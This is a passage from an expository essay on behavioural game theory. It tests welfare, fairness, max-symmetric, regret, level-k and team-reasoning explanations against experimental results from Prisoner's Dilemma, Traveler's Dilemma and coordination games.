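The fairness rule can favour one action over the other only if the game is asymmetric. Suppose mutual cooperation paid Row 4 and Column 2. Mutual defection would then be the only equal outcome, so a fairness player would defect, while a welfare player would still cooperate for the total of 6. Charness, Frechette and Qin (2005) studied Prisoner's Dilemmas in which players could commit in advance to paying the other for cooperating. Mutual cooperation was substantially more likely when these payments brought the payoffs from mutual cooperation closer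 together than when they pushed them apart. A taste for equality would explain this, but not a taste for large totals, since the payments only move money between the players. However, the payments also changed how much each player could gain by defecting, and people played several rounds with changing partners.

### Raising the reward for mutual cooperation

Charness, Rigotti and Rustichini (2016), in *Social surplus determines cooperation rates in the one-shot Prisoner’s Dilemma*, had 348 people in Santa Barbara make a single choice each, for real dollars. A lone defector got $7, a lone cooperator $1, and two defectors $2 each. Only the payoff from mutual cooperation differed between groups:

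| Payoff each if both cooperate | Total if both cooperate | Total if one defects | Welfare rule | Cooperated | Average guess of players |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $3 | $6 | $8 | Either | 23% | 32% |
| $4 | $8 | $8 | Either | 34% | 43% |
| $5 | $10 | $8 | Cooperate | 51% | 48% |
| $6 | $12 | $8 | Cooperate | 60% | 58% |

Max symmetric leads to cooperation in all four games, and most of the own-payoff rules lead to defection in all four, so a fixed mixture of these rules would not produce the rise in cooperation. The welfare rule fits the data better. Suppose 56% of people follow it, tossing a coin when the actions tie, and everyone else defects. Cooperation would then be 28% in the two games with lower rewards, where the actions tie, and 56% in the other two. The actual pooled rates were 29% and 56%. Although the 56% assumption was taken from the data, the prediction that cooperation halves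 in the games with lower rewards follows from the rule.

This fit is less impressive than it looks. Cooperation also rose by about 10 points within each pair of games, where the rule predicts no change, although these smaller increases were only weakly significant. A straight line in which cooperation rises by about 12 points for each extra dollar fits the results about as well.

The players' guesses are a bigger problem for the rule. After choosing, each player guessed what share of people had cooperated, earning $3 if the guess was within five percentage points. Only one of the 24 people who guessed below 10% had cooperated, while all 12 who guessed 90% or more had. After Charness and colleagues accounted for these guesses, an extra dollar raised cooperation by only about 3 points. A welfare player ignores what others will do, so this pattern looks more like a social preference combined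 with beliefs about what others will do.

People may have chosen first and then adjusted their guesses to match. To check, the experimenters asked another 199 people to guess without playing. Their average guess also rose with the reward, from 46% to 63%, so people expect others to respond to the reward. This does not show whether the players' own guesses caused their choices.

Mistakes by selfish players are unlikely to explain the cooperation. In three of the four games, quantal response, a model of players who make mistakes, predicts that selfish players will cooperate less when they expect others to cooperate, but people cooperated more. Confusion doesn't seem to be the reason either, because students with higher scores on the SAT, an American college admission test, cooperated somewhat more often, even though they expected less cooperation from others.

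### Risk, temptation and efficiency

Raising the reward for mutual cooperation makes cooperating more efficient, but it also makes defecting less tempting. Mengel (2018), in *Risk and Temptation*, tried to separate such influences by comparing 96 Prisoner's Dilemma studies with more than 3,500 participants in all. Three measures summarise the payoffs:

risk = (both defect − lone cooperator) / both defect

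temptation = (lone defector − both cooperate) / lone defector

efficiency = (both cooperate − both defect) / both cooperate

Each term is one player's payoff in the named outcome. With payoffs of 3, 0, 5 and 1, risk is 1, temptation is 0.4 and efficiency is 0.67.

Mengel found that risk best explained the differences in cooperation between one-shot games, while temptation best explained those between finitely repeated games. Risk is calculated from the same two payoffs that a maxmin player compares. A player who applies maxmin strictly always defects, but one who applies it by degree would cooperate more often as the difference between those payoffs shrinks. The one-shot result therefore favours caution about one's own payoff over the welfare rule as an explanation.

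In a post for LSE Business Review, a London School of Economics blog, Mengel gives the example of a television show in which two finalists each choose whether to split or steal a jackpot. If only one steals, that person takes everything, and if both steal, both get nothing. Splitting carries no risk in the sense above, because a person whose opponent steals gets nothing either way, and contestants split surprisingly often. The welfare rule would not explain this, because the pair wins the whole jackpot whether both split or only one steals. Max symmetric would explain it, and so might the wish not to look greedy on television.

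Gächter, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *The Role of Payoff Parameters for Cooperation in the One-Shot Prisoner's Dilemma*, reanalysed the 73 games in Mengel's data that people played once or with changing partners. Some of these games were not strict Prisoner's Dilemmas. In the 36 strict Prisoner's Dilemmas where mutual cooperation also gave the largest total payoff, risk had no significant effect on cooperation.

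Another 30 games were strict Prisoner's Dilemmas in which the total payoff was at least as large when one player defected as when both cooperated. The welfare rule recommends both actions in all of these games, so cooperation should not depend on efficiency. But cooperation rose by about 4 points for every 0.1 increase in efficiency. This counts against the welfare rule and in favour of a graded version of max symmetric, which compares the same two payoffs as the efficiency measure. However, the games came from many laboratories with different instructions, and these differences may also have affected cooperation.

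Gächter and colleagues then designed eight games that varied the three measures independently. Mutual cooperation always paid each player 500 points. A group of students in Nottingham and a group of online workers played all eight games without feedback. In a separate study, 1,609 online workers played one game each.

| Lone defector | Lone cooperator | Both defect | Students, all games | Workers, all games | Workers, one game |
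|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 600 | 90 | 200 | 49% | 59% | 61% |
| 600 | 20 | 200 | 45% | 60% | 64% |
| 800 | 90 | 200 | 36% | 47% | 59% |
| 800 | 20 | 200 | 38% | 40% | 53% |
| 600 | 180 | 400 | 38% | 50% | 47% |
| 600 | 40 | 400 | 33% | 48% | 50% |
| 800 | 180 | 400 | 28% | 45% | 56% |
| 800 | 40 | 400 | 28% | 42% | 53% |

Risk made no significant difference in any group. Greater efficiency raised cooperation in every group, by about 10 points among students and 8 among people who played one game. Greater temptation lowered cooperation by about 10 points in the groups that played all eight games, but had no effect on people who played only one. The researchers suggest that people notice the temptation more when they see it change from game to game.

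Among the workers who played one game, only the payoffs from both players choosing the same action mattered, as a graded max symmetric rule predicts. A graded welfare rule also predicts less cooperation when the lone defector gets 800, since the total from lone defection is then closer to 1,000, the total from mutual cooperation. Cooperation was lower in that case only among people who saw several games. But the workers who played one game may not have studied the payoffs closely, since their expectations about the other player depended mainly on which action was labeled "A".

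For the groups that played all eight games, each person's choices can also be compared across games. In every game, the welfare rule and max symmetric recommend cooperating, while maxmax, maxmin and minimax regret recommend defecting. Yet 67% of the students and 70% of the workers switched between games, so most people evidently do not apply one all-or-nothing rule throughout. Fairness players would switch, because they toss a coin each time, but their choices would not depend on efficiency.

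Gächter and colleagues suggest several motives that could explain the effect of efficiency. Estimates by Blanco, Engelmann and Normann (2011) suggest that many people dislike inequality, and these people may focus on the two equal outcomes and prefer the one that pays more. Others may care about the total, think as a team, or feel that their own cooperation somehow makes the other player's more likely. All these motives would make cooperation rise with efficiency, so the experiment can't separate them. Miettinen and colleagues (2020) designed an experiment to do so, comparing six utility functions in a Prisoner's Dilemma where one player moves first.

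Choices in related games vary just as widely. *Modeling Human Behavior with Type Vectors Using AI* (Jackson, Manning and colleagues, 2026) analyses the choices of 78,657 people in eight games. One is a public goods game, in which people decide how much to pay into a shared pot, but none is a Prisoner's Dilemma. Some people chose the Nash equilibrium action and others chose the action that maximises the total payoff, but the choices as a whole matched neither. Most of the data come from classrooms, and many participants played without payment.

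### Game harmony

Another approach is to predict cooperation from how closely the players' interests agree across the whole payoff table. In *Positive Harmony Transformations and Equilibrium Selection in Two-Player Games*, Zizzo (2004) measures a game's *harmony* by the correlation between the two players' payoffs, with every outcome weighted equally. Harmony is 1 in Hi-Lo, where whatever is better for one player is better for the other, and −1 in a zero-sum game. In the Prisoner's Dilemma above, it is −0.69.

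Harmony doesn't specify an action, so it isn't a rule of choice. One advantage it has over sums and gaps is that it stays the same when one player's payoffs change to a different unit or zero.

In experiments by Zizzo and Tan, the correlation between harmony and cooperation rates was above 0.8 for a set of well-known games and above 0.55 for randomly generated ones. Zizzo suggests that a harmonious game may remind people of situations where everybody gains by cooperating, or prompt them to think as a team.

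The measure also tracks cooperation in the later experiments. In the four games of Charness and colleagues, harmony rises from −0.73 to −0.71, −0.58 and −0.38 as the reward for mutual cooperation increases, and cooperation rises too. In the eight games of Gächter and colleagues, harmony's correlation with the cooperation rates in the table is 0.92 for the students, 0.75 for the workers who played every game, and 0.65 for those who played only one.

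Harmony can fail to reflect an obvious incentive, though. Raising the lone defector's payoff from 5 to 8 in the original game makes defecting much more tempting, but harmony barely changes, from −0.69 to −0.68.

### The Traveler's Dilemma

The economist Kaushik Basu introduced the Traveler's Dilemma in 1994 with a story about two travelers who bought identical antiques, which an airline lost. Each traveler separately claims a whole number of dollars, say from 2 to 100. Both receive the lower claim, and a bonus, say $2, goes from the person who claimed more to the person who claimed less. If the claims are $100 and $60, the travelers get $58 and $62, respectively. If the claims are equal, both get what they claimed.

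The best response to a claim of 100 is 99, which pays 101. The best response to 99 is 98, and so on down to 2, the only Nash equilibrium. *Diversity enables the jump towards cooperation for the Traveler’s Dilemma* calls this argument the "stairway to hell".

| Rule | Claim |
|---|---|
| Welfare | 100 |
| Max symmetric | 100 |
| Maxmax | 99 |
| Minimax regret | 96 to 100 |
| Maxmin | 2 |
| Fairness | Any |

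The two payoffs always sum to twice the lower claim, because the bonus only moves from one traveller to the other. A welfare player therefore claims 100, hoping for a total of 200. A maxmax player claims 99, hoping to receive 101. A maxmin player claims 2, because any higher claim pays nothing if the other traveller claims 2. A fairness player is indifferent, as in every symmetric game.

Minimax regret selects claims from 96 to 100, which all keep the largest possible regret down to 3. A player who claims 100 when the other claims 50 gets 48 but could have had 51 by claiming 49, a regret of 3. The higher claimant's regret is never more than 3. A player who claims 40 when the other claims 100 gets 42 but could have had 101 by claiming 99, a regret of 59.

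A level-1 player, who expects a random claim, chooses a claim in the same range. Raising a claim by 1 earns 1 more against anyone who claims even more, but risks losing the bonus or having to pay it. The two effects balance when the claim is about twice the bonus below the maximum, here at 96 or 97.

When the bonus in the Traveler's Dilemma is small, high claims reveal little about players' motives, because the welfare rule, max symmetric, maxmax, minimax regret and level-1 reasoning all lead to claims between 90 and 100. *A Model of Human Cooperation in Social Dilemmas* (Capraro, 2013) reports that 38 of 45 game theorists made claims in that range, though they surely knew the argument for claiming 2.

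In the Traveler's Dilemma, the welfare rule predicts that changing the bonus has no effect, since the total payoff doesn't depend on it. Max symmetric, maxmax and maxmin also predict no effect. Goeree and Holt had 50 students choose claims from 180 to 300, once with a bonus of 5 and once with a bonus of 180, with other games in between. With the bonus of 5, roughly 80% claimed 300 and the average claim was 280. With the bonus of 180, close to 80% claimed 180 and the average was 201.

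No mixture of the four rules with fixed weights can produce such a reversal. Minimax regret predicts it well, with claims of 290 to 300 for the small bonus and exactly 180 for the large one. A level-1 player would claim about 290 for the small bonus and 180 for the large one. Minimax regret and level-1 reasoning both use only the player's own payoffs.

Capra, Goeree and colleagues (1999), in *Anomalous Behavior in a Traveler's Dilemma?*, varied the bonus in smaller steps, with claims from 80 to 200 and a new partner each round. Goeree and Holt give the averages for the last three rounds, which the table sets beside the claims that the two methods predict and the harmony of each game:

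| Bonus | 5 | 10 | 20 | 25 | 50 | 80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average claim | 195 | 186 | 119 | 138 | 85 | 81 |
| Minimax regret | 190–200 | 180–200 | 160–200 | 150–200 | 100–200 | 81 |
| Level-1, roughly | 190 | 180 | 160 | 150 | 100 | 80 |
| Harmony | 0.94 | 0.78 | 0.34 | 0.14 | −0.51 | −0.77 |

Claims fell as the bonus grew, apart from one reversal. The predictions of minimax regret and level-1 reasoning are about right for the smallest and largest bonuses but too high for those in between. Part of the gap between predicted and actual claims may be due to learning, because these players had seen what others claimed. With a bonus of 5, however, claims moved away from the equilibrium with experience, rising from about 180 in the first round to 196 in the fifth. Harmony falls steadily as the bonus grows, because a larger transfer increases the conflict between the travellers' interests.

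Basu, Becchetti and Stanca (2011), in *Experiments with the traveler's dilemma*, changed each player's bonus separately. Changing only a person's own bonus had the same effect on their claims as changing both bonuses, which again suggests that people look mainly at their own payoffs. But people with a low bonus claimed less when the other player's bonus was high. A rule that uses only a player's own payoffs can't explain that, so at least some people must have considered the other player's incentives.

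Capraro proposes one explanation for both dilemmas. People imagine acting together, estimate how likely the other player is to break ranks, and cooperate just enough to earn what they would expect on that basis. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the estimated probability of breaking ranks is

(lone defector − both cooperate) / (lone defector − both defect)

Suppose a lone defector gets 20 cents, a lone cooperator gets nothing, and each player gets 15 cents if both cooperate or 5 cents if both defect. The probability is then 5/15, or one third, so a cooperator expects 2/3 × 15 = 10 cents, more than the 5 cents from mutual defection. Each player also earns 10 cents on average if both cooperate half the time, so the model predicts 50% cooperation. Two experiments with these payoffs found cooperation rates of 58% and 65%.

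In Goeree and Holt's version of the Traveler's Dilemma, the model predicts claims of 296 or 297 with the small bonus and 180 with the large one. Its formula has no adjustable numbers, so it also makes definite predictions for the games that Charness and colleagues ran later. It predicts cooperation rates of 0%, 5%, 39% and 75%, while the actual rates were 23%, 34%, 51% and 60%. The model correctly predicts that cooperation rises with the reward but greatly exaggerates the increase.

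## Coordination on the best or the most equal outcome

In the Prisoner's Dilemma and the Traveler's Dilemma, a player can gain by letting the other player down. Coordination games remove that temptation. Both players want to match, and the difficulty is knowing where. In Hi-Lo, both get 2 if they choose High together and 1 if they choose Low together. In the meeting game, A pays 7 to Row and 4 to Column, B pays 4 and 7, and the compromise E pays 5 each. Players who fail to match get nothing in either game. The rules lead to these choices:

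| Rule | Hi-Lo | Row in the meeting game | Column in the meeting game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maxmax | High | A | B |
| Minimax regret | High | A | B |
| Maxmin | Either | Any | Any |
| Max symmetric | High | No recommendation | No recommendation |
| Welfare | High | A or B | A or B |
| Fairness | Either | Any | Any |

Four of the six rules lead to High in Hi-Lo. A minimax regret player, for instance, chooses High because the regret is 1 if that choice is wrong, compared with 2 for wrongly choosing Low. Level-1 players also choose High. So people's success in Hi-Lo can't be used to tell whether they were looking at the total or only at their own payoff.

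The rules do much worse in the meeting game. Two maxmax players go to different places, and so do two minimax regret players. Welfare players compare totals of 11 at A, 11 at B and 10 at E, so each tosses a coin between A and B. They meet half the time and average 2.75 each, while meeting at E would give them 5 each.

The fairness rule doesn't lead to E, even though E is the only meeting place where both players get the same payoff. A mismatch pays both players 0, which is also equal, so a fairness player is indifferent between meeting at E and waiting at A while the other player waits at B.

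Now suppose Column gets 1 point for every mismatch. The gap is then 1 for a mismatch, 3 at A or B, and 0 at E, so both fairness players choose E. The three meetings are still the equilibria, with the same payoffs. It would be odd if that 1 point determined whether people notice that E is fair.

Equality can guide players in an ordinary coordination game only if they first set aside the failed outcomes and then compare the payoff gaps among the rest. In the meeting game, a player can cross out the cells with zero payoffs. In general, the player has to find the equilibria, and whether a cell is an equilibrium depends on the payoffs in other cells. So this two-step fairness rule, unlike an elementary rule, can't score each outcome separately.

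There is also a selfish reason to choose E. Max symmetric does not select an action in the original game, because the players get different payoffs from meeting at A. But the game becomes symmetric if the players think of their actions as "my favourite", "your favourite" and "the compromise". Two players who both choose their own favourite fail to meet, as do two who both choose the other's favourite, so max symmetric selects the compromise, E. People who choose E may therefore care about equality, or they may only have noticed that it is the one place where two people who think alike will meet.

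### Labels that help and payoffs that get in the way

People can also coordinate on something unrelated to payoffs. The economist Thomas Schelling used the term *focal point* for an equilibrium that players settle on because some feature of it stands out to both. *Focal points in experimental bargaining games* recounts his example of two army commanders who stop at the same prominent place without communicating, even though this may leave one with more territory.

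In *The Power of Focal Points Is Limited*, Crawford, Gneezy and Rottenstreich (2008) tested how much payoff differences weaken focal points. They asked people to imagine playing with a random University of Chicago student. Each player chose between two Chicago skyscrapers, the famous Sears Tower and the AT&T Building, and both earned money only if they chose the same one. When the payoffs were equal, pairs usually succeeded. When each player earned slightly more at a different building, pairs did no better than chance.

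In each version, the two buildings have the same total payoff and the same gap between payoffs. Players who follow the welfare rule or the two-step fairness rule would therefore choose at random in both versions, so these rules explain the failure to coordinate but not the success. Maxmax players would always choose different buildings in the unequal version.

The same researchers also ran games with three options, drawn as slices of a pie, with one slice in a different colour. Faillo, Smerilli and Sugden (2017), in *Bounded best-response and collective-optimality reasoning in coordination games*, report the results for four of them:

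| Two plain slices | Coloured slice | Chose the coloured slice | Welfare rule | Two-step fairness rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6, 5 and 5, 6 | 5, 5 | 90% | Plain | Coloured |
| 10, 5 and 5, 10 | 5, 5 | 83% | Plain | Coloured |
| 6, 5 and 5, 6 | 7, 5 | 29% | Coloured | Plain |
| 6, 7 and 7, 6 | 7, 5 | 7% | Plain | Plain |

The game in the top row is nearly the same as the meeting game, and almost everyone chose the compromise. In three of the four games most people chose against the welfare rule, while the two-step fairness rule correctly predicts which way most people chose in all four. Choosing 5, 5 over 10, 5 also gives a higher expected total. Two players who toss a coin between the plain slices meet half the time, so their total averages 7.5, compared with a certain 10 if both choose the coloured slice.

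The colour probably helped people coordinate, but they can do so without it. Faillo and colleagues also describe games by Bett, Poulsen and Poulsen (2016) in which no label stood out. When the options paid the two players (6, 6), (6, 7) or (7, 6), everyone chose (6, 6). When the equal option paid only 5 each, 78% still chose it.

Unequal payoffs could disrupt coordination because the players disagree about which outcome is better or because they dislike the inequality itself. Isoni, Sugden and Zheng (2020), in *The Pizza Night Game*, distinguished between these explanations with 200 students at the University of East Anglia. Two discs lay on a grid between a pair of players, and each disc had a stated value to each player. Each player claimed discs without seeing the other's claim, and neither got anything if both claimed the same disc. In some games each player had one disc close by, which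 gave them an obvious way to divide the discs.

The game in the title is about a couple who have two pizzerias to choose from and like both equally, but one of them enjoys pizza more than the other. Wherever they meet, the same person does better, so there is inequality but nothing to disagree about. Isoni and colleagues calculated how often two random players would reach an agreement:

| Game | Example payoffs in pounds | No helpful cue | Each player has a close disc |
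|---|---|---|---|
| Equal payoffs | 13, 13 or 13, 13 | 46% | 80% |
| Pizza Night | 13, 8 or 13, 8 | 44% | 73% |
| Conflict of interest | 13, 8 or 8, 13 | 38% | 51% |

With close discs to guide them, players coordinated almost as well on unequal payoffs as on equal ones. Conflict of interest reduced coordination far more, but the cue still helped, since 51% is well above 38%. Isoni, Poulsen and colleagues (2013) had also found that such cues are powerful in *Focal points in tacit bargaining problems*. In *Focal points and payoff information in tacit bargaining*, Isoni, Poulsen and colleagues (2019) had people play knowing only their own payoffs. That knowledge can't help two people coordinate, yet players did not ignore it, and the cues had only small effects.

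*The Pizza Night Game* also tests the welfare rule in a variant of Hi-Lo where one agreement pays £17 to one player and £4 to the other, while the alternative pays both £4. The player who gets £4 either way has no selfish reason to prefer one agreement, so maxmax, maxmin, minimax regret and level-1 reasoning all predict that this player chooses at random. The welfare rule favours the agreement that pays £17, while the two-step fairness rule favours £4 each. With no helpful cue, 94% of the people in this position who claimed a single disc claimed the one that let the other player have £17.

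Across all the amounts Isoni and colleagues used, the figure was 90%. In another variant, people could raise the other player's payoff to match their own, again at no cost, and 89% did so. Whether the help made the outcome equal or unequal evidently didn't matter. These players may have wanted the larger total, but they may also have expected the other player to go for the £17 and left that disc free, as a level-2 player would.

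### Trading equality against the total

Schelling suspected that fairness can make an outcome stand out. He described a game in which two people each claim part of $100 and get nothing if their claims total more than $100. Nearly everyone in his informal sample claimed $50.

López-Pérez, Pintér and Kiss (2015), in *Does Payoff Equity Facilitate Coordination?*, tested the two-step fairness rule in 12 games with two equilibria each. In Madrid, 126 students played six of the games and 94 played the other six, all without feedback. Each point was worth 10 cents. Unlike the games discussed so far, these often pay players something when they fail to match.

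| Experiment | More equal equilibrium | Other equilibrium | Extra total in the other | Chose the more equal one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 120, 120 | 90, 160 | 10 | 83% |
| 1 | 110, 110 | 75, 140 | −5 | 77% |
| 1 | 115, 115 | 120, 105 | −5 | 71% |
| 1 | 90, 90 | 110, 100 | 30 | 60% |
| 1 | 120, 100 | 190, 95 | 65 | 60% |
| 1 | 40, 40 | 90, 100 | 110 | 37% |
| 2 | 75, 75 | 70, 40 | −40 | 55% |
| 2 | 70, 70 | 80, 60 | 0 | 54% |
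| 2 | 75, 65 | 85, 55 | 0 | 46% |
| 2 | 50, 50 | 70, 55 | 25 | 29% |
| 2 | 65, 50 | 60, 90 | 35 | 14% |
| 2 | 50, 40 | 120, 100 | 130 | 6% |

People follow neither rule consistently. In the top row, 83% chose the equal outcome although the other had a slightly larger total. In the bottom row, almost everyone accepted a slightly less equal outcome to earn more than twice as much. In the first experiment, the share choosing the more equal equilibrium fell by about 3 percentage points for each extra 10 points in the other equilibrium's total payoff, and rose by about 2 for each extra 10 points in the gap between its payoffs. These estimates are rough because they are based on only six games.

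The first experiment also makes equality look more important than it probably is. In four of its games, the more equal equilibrium is also *risk dominant*, which roughly means that players would lose more by abandoning it alone than by abandoning the other equilibrium alone. Risk dominance predicted 66% of the choices in that experiment, and the two-step fairness rule predicted 65%. For the second experiment, López-Pérez and colleagues chose payoffs so that risk dominance, maxmin and level-1 reasoning never favoured the more equal equilibrium. When both equilibria had the same total payoff, people split almost evenly between them.

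Caution may explain the weak result for 75, 75. That outcome has the larger total, the smaller gap and the highest payoff for each player, but anyone who aimed for it risked ending up with 15.

The game with equilibria at (120, 100) and (190, 95) shows why setting aside failed outcomes matters. One of its mismatches pays both players 80, so the plain fairness rule selects that outcome and predicts a different action for Row than the two-step rule does. A small majority of Row players, about 58%, chose the action that the two-step rule predicts.

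López-Pérez and colleagues doubt that people choose the equal equilibrium because they dislike inequality. In that same game, even fairly mild inequality aversion would make a player aim for the more equal outcome whatever they expected the other to do, and 60% aimed for it. In the game with 75, 75, no amount of inequality aversion would have that effect, yet nearly as many players, 55%, aimed for the equal outcome. Equality may just help people guess which outcome others will aim for. The two games also differ in other ways, so this is only weak evidence.

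Pairs who can negotiate also trade off equality against total earnings. In *Efficiency versus equality in bargaining*, Galeotti, Montero and Poulsen (2019) varied the agreements that pairs could reach. Pairs avoided equal earnings when another agreement was a Pareto improvement. Even when there was none, a large proportion chose an unequal agreement with the largest total. More pairs did so when that agreement gave one player larger earnings, which also increased the inequality.

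An earlier version, *Focality and Efficiency-Equality Tradeoffs in Bargaining* (2015), describes the bargaining as unstructured, so neither player in these pairs had to choose an action alone. Galeotti and colleagues also observed a compromise effect, in which people's choice between two agreements depends on what else is available. A rule that scores each outcome separately, such as the welfare rule or the fairness rule, cannot produce this effect, but the mutual advantage measure of Karpus and Radzvilas could.

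### Outcomes that nobody can tell apart

Welfare players can fail to coordinate in the meeting game because A and B have the same total. Team reasoning, in which players ask what is best for the group and do their part in it, offers a way around such ties. If the players have no way to agree on A or B, aiming for their larger total works only half the time and yields a combined payoff of 5.5 on average. E yields a total of 10 every time, so it is the best the group can achieve without such agreement.

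Faillo and colleagues compared this theory with level-k reasoning in 18 games, which 126 students in Trento played without feedback. Each game showed three circles with text such as "You get 10, the other gets 9". Players who clicked the same circle received those amounts in euros, and players who clicked different circles got nothing. Two of the circles were always a pair, either identical or mirror images of each other. Only their positions on the screen told players which was which, and few people used the positions to coordinate. Team reasoners therefore choose the odd circle in every game, even when it pays less than the pair. These are 11 of the games:

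| The pair | Odd circle | Chose the odd circle | Welfare rule | Two-step fairness rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10, 10 and 10, 10 | 11, 9 | 18% | Any | Pair |
| 11, 10 and 10, 11 | 12, 9 | 20% | Any | Pair |
| 12, 9 and 9, 12 | 11, 10 | 69% | Any | Odd |
| 11, 9 and 9, 11 | 10, 10 | 89% | Any | Odd |
| 10, 10 and 10, 10 | 9, 9 | 14% | Pair | Any |
| 10, 9 and 9, 10 | 9, 8 | 6% | Pair | Any |
| 10, 9 and 9, 10 | 8, 8 | 44% | Pair | Odd |
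| 10, 9 and 9, 10 | 9, 9 | 69% | Pair | Odd |
| 10, 10 and 10, 10 | 11, 10 | 49% | Odd | Pair |
| 10, 10 and 10, 10 | 12, 11 | 71% | Odd | Pair |
| 10, 10 and 10, 10 | 11, 11 | 96% | Odd | Any |

In the top four games, every circle has the same total, so the welfare rule doesn't favor any of them. People overwhelmingly chose the odd circle when it was the most equal and avoided it when it was the least equal. Avoiding it made them less likely to coordinate, because two people who choose at random between the remaining pair pick the same circle only half the time.

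Equality still mattered when the totals differed. When an odd circle paid each player 11, 96% of people chose it. When it paid one player 12 and the other 11, only 71% did, even though neither player was worse off.

Team reasoning predicts badly when the odd circle pays 9 each and both of the others pay 10 each. A team reasoner would choose the odd circle, because 9 for certain is better than an even chance of 10, but only 14% of players did. The welfare rule predicts this game well, but it fails when the other two circles each pay 10 to one player and 9 to the other, with a different player getting the 10 in each. Each of these circles still has a larger total than the odd one, but 69% now chose 9 each. Perhaps the disagreement over who should get the 10 made people notice that they had no way to settle on a circle.

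Level-k reasoning can't explain the 69% either. If level-0 players choose at random, no higher-level player chooses the odd circle in this game, because some other circle always pays better. Assuming that players are inequality-averse doesn't help, because they would have to prefer getting 9 each to getting 10 themselves while the other player gets 9. That would mean burning money to remove their own advantage, which Fehr and Schmidt considered very implausible.

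Putting the welfare rule at level 0 would not help, because level-0 players would then choose within the pair and everyone above them would respond by doing the same. Faillo and colleagues warn against going further and counting team reasoning as level-0 behaviour. A level-k model could then "explain" almost any success at coordination, since higher-level players would only copy the level-0 players.

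Max symmetric does rather well here if players think of circles by their descriptions. Two people who both click "You get 10, the other gets 9" have clicked different circles, so the rule leads to 9 each when the pair is unequal. It leads to the pair when both circles pay 10 each. But when the odd circle pays one player 11 and the other 10, the game is not symmetric and the rule doesn't apply, yet 69% also chose the odd circle there.

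Results from other experiments are also mixed. Faillo and colleagues describe a game that Nicholas Bardsley and others ran in Amsterdam and Nottingham, with four options that paid each player 10 and one that paid each player 9. Large majorities in Amsterdam chose the 9, as team reasoning predicts. In Nottingham people chose all five options about equally often, which neither theory predicts. The Amsterdam participants had also played games in which the option that differed from the rest was the natural one to coordinate on, which may have led them to choose the 9.

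Andrew Colman, Briony Pulford and Catherine Lawrence compared the theories in 2014, using larger payoff tables. Faillo and colleagues see some evidence of team reasoning in the results, but they think many people behaved like level-0 or level-1 players, possibly because the tables were too hard to think about. In *Novel evidence of team reasoning in spatially-framed experimental bargaining games* (2025), Isoni and Sugden found that players claimed near discs significantly more often than far ones, in line with team reasoning. Some players did not take the advantage the layout gave them.

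### The argument from Hi-Lo

The theorists who developed team reasoning did not rest their case mainly on games with three circles. Michael Bacharach, Robert Sugden, Natalie Gold and Andrew Colman argue that Hi-Lo already shows that social preferences are not enough. Their argument runs as follows:

1. People choose High in Hi-Lo, and it is obviously the right choice.
2. Players who look for a best response have a reason to choose High only if they expect the other to choose High. The other player is in the same position, so each expectation depends on another one. Expecting Low is just as consistent.
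3. Social preferences change the payoffs in the table, but both equilibria remain.
4. So an explanation of why people choose High has to change how players reason, and not only what they want.

The third premise is easy to check for players who care about the total. Replacing each payoff with the sum gives this table:

| | Column: High | Column: Low |
|---|---|---|
| **Row: High** | 4, 4 | 0, 0 |
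| **Row: Low** | 0, 0 | 2, 2 |

This is still Hi-Lo with larger numbers, and Low is still the best response to Low. Inequality aversion changes nothing, because both players always receive the same payoff. The philosopher Hein Duijf proved the point for a wide class of preferences. If players attach any fixed weights to their own and the other's payoffs, each outcome's value is the original payoff times the sum of the weights. Both equilibria remain if that sum is positive, but if it is negative, High is no longer a best response to High.

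Rabin's model of kindness also leaves both equilibria in place. If both players choose Low, neither could help the other by switching alone, so neither is being unkind.

John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten adopted the principle that players choose the equilibrium that is best for everyone. Sugden and the philosopher Martin Hollis replied that this is a principle of rationality only for players who already think of themselves as a team.

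The second premise is weaker than it looks. Suppose Row thinks Column will choose High with probability p. High then gives Row an average payoff of 2p and Low gives 1 − p, so High is better whenever p is above one third. Row can therefore do better with High even if Column is more likely to choose Low. A level-1 player, who treats both of Column's actions as equally likely, chooses High without caring about anyone else's payoff or thinking as part of a team.

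Defenders of team reasoning can answer that this explains the choice without justifying it, since the level-1 player succeeds by holding a false belief about the other player. That is a fair reply if the question is what makes High rational. But Hi-Lo can't show how people actually reason, because both theories predict the same choice in it. That evidence has to come from games like those in Trento.

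### Turning the welfare rule into a preference

Duijf accepts that ordinary social preferences leave both equilibria in place, but he denies that every preference does. He supposes that people care about the group actions they take part in. Write T(a, b) for how good an outcome is for the team. Row's utility is then

U = γ·own payoff + δ·max_b T(a, b)

Gamma (γ) is the weight on Row's own payoff. Delta (δ) is the weight on the best result for the team that Row's action could have been part of, whatever Column in fact does. If T is 2 when both choose High, 1 when both choose Low and 0 otherwise, Row's utilities in Hi-Lo are:

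| | Column: High | Column: Low |
|---|---|---|
| **Row: High** | 2γ + 2δ | 2δ |
| **Row: Low** | δ | γ + δ |

When δ is larger than γ, High is the best response even to Low, so the only equilibrium is for both players to choose High. The same utility can produce cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma used throughout. If T is the total and δ is more than twice γ, Row cooperates whatever Column does.

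If γ is 0 and T is the total, Row's utility is

max_b [u(a, b) + v(a, b)]

up to a constant factor. That is exactly the score a welfare player gives to an action. Duijf's reply therefore works, in this case, by writing the welfare rule down as a preference.

The preference is strange, however. If Row chooses High and Column chooses Low, both get nothing, and Row's utility is 2δ. If Row chooses Low and Column chooses High, both again get nothing, but Row's utility is only δ. Duijf suggests that Row feels better in the first case for having done their part in the better plan. People may well feel that way, but this is no longer a preference about how much anybody receives. No potential function could express it, because the two mismatches have the same payoff profile.

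Duijf has therefore refuted the claim that no change in payoffs can account for High. His proofs do support a narrower claim, that caring about totals, gaps or kindness does not account for it. Gold and Sugden had allowed that some change in payoffs might account for High, but doubted that any could be *credible*. Duijf also takes the value of each outcome to the team as given, and leaves open whether a player could work out that value without reasoning as a team.

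### Where the welfare rule and team reasoning part ways

The welfare rule leads to High because it replaces best response instead of changing the payoffs. In Hi-Lo, it works the same way as team reasoning for a team that wants the largest total payoff.

Team reasoners and welfare players choose differently when several outcomes tie for best. A team reasoner also considers whether the players can reach an outcome together, while a welfare player considers only how good it would be. For example, two players might be paid only if they choose the same option, with four options that pay each player 10 and a fifth that pays each player 9. Two welfare players choose at random among the first four, so they match a quarter of the time and average 2.5 each. Two team reasoners both choose the fifth and get 9 each.

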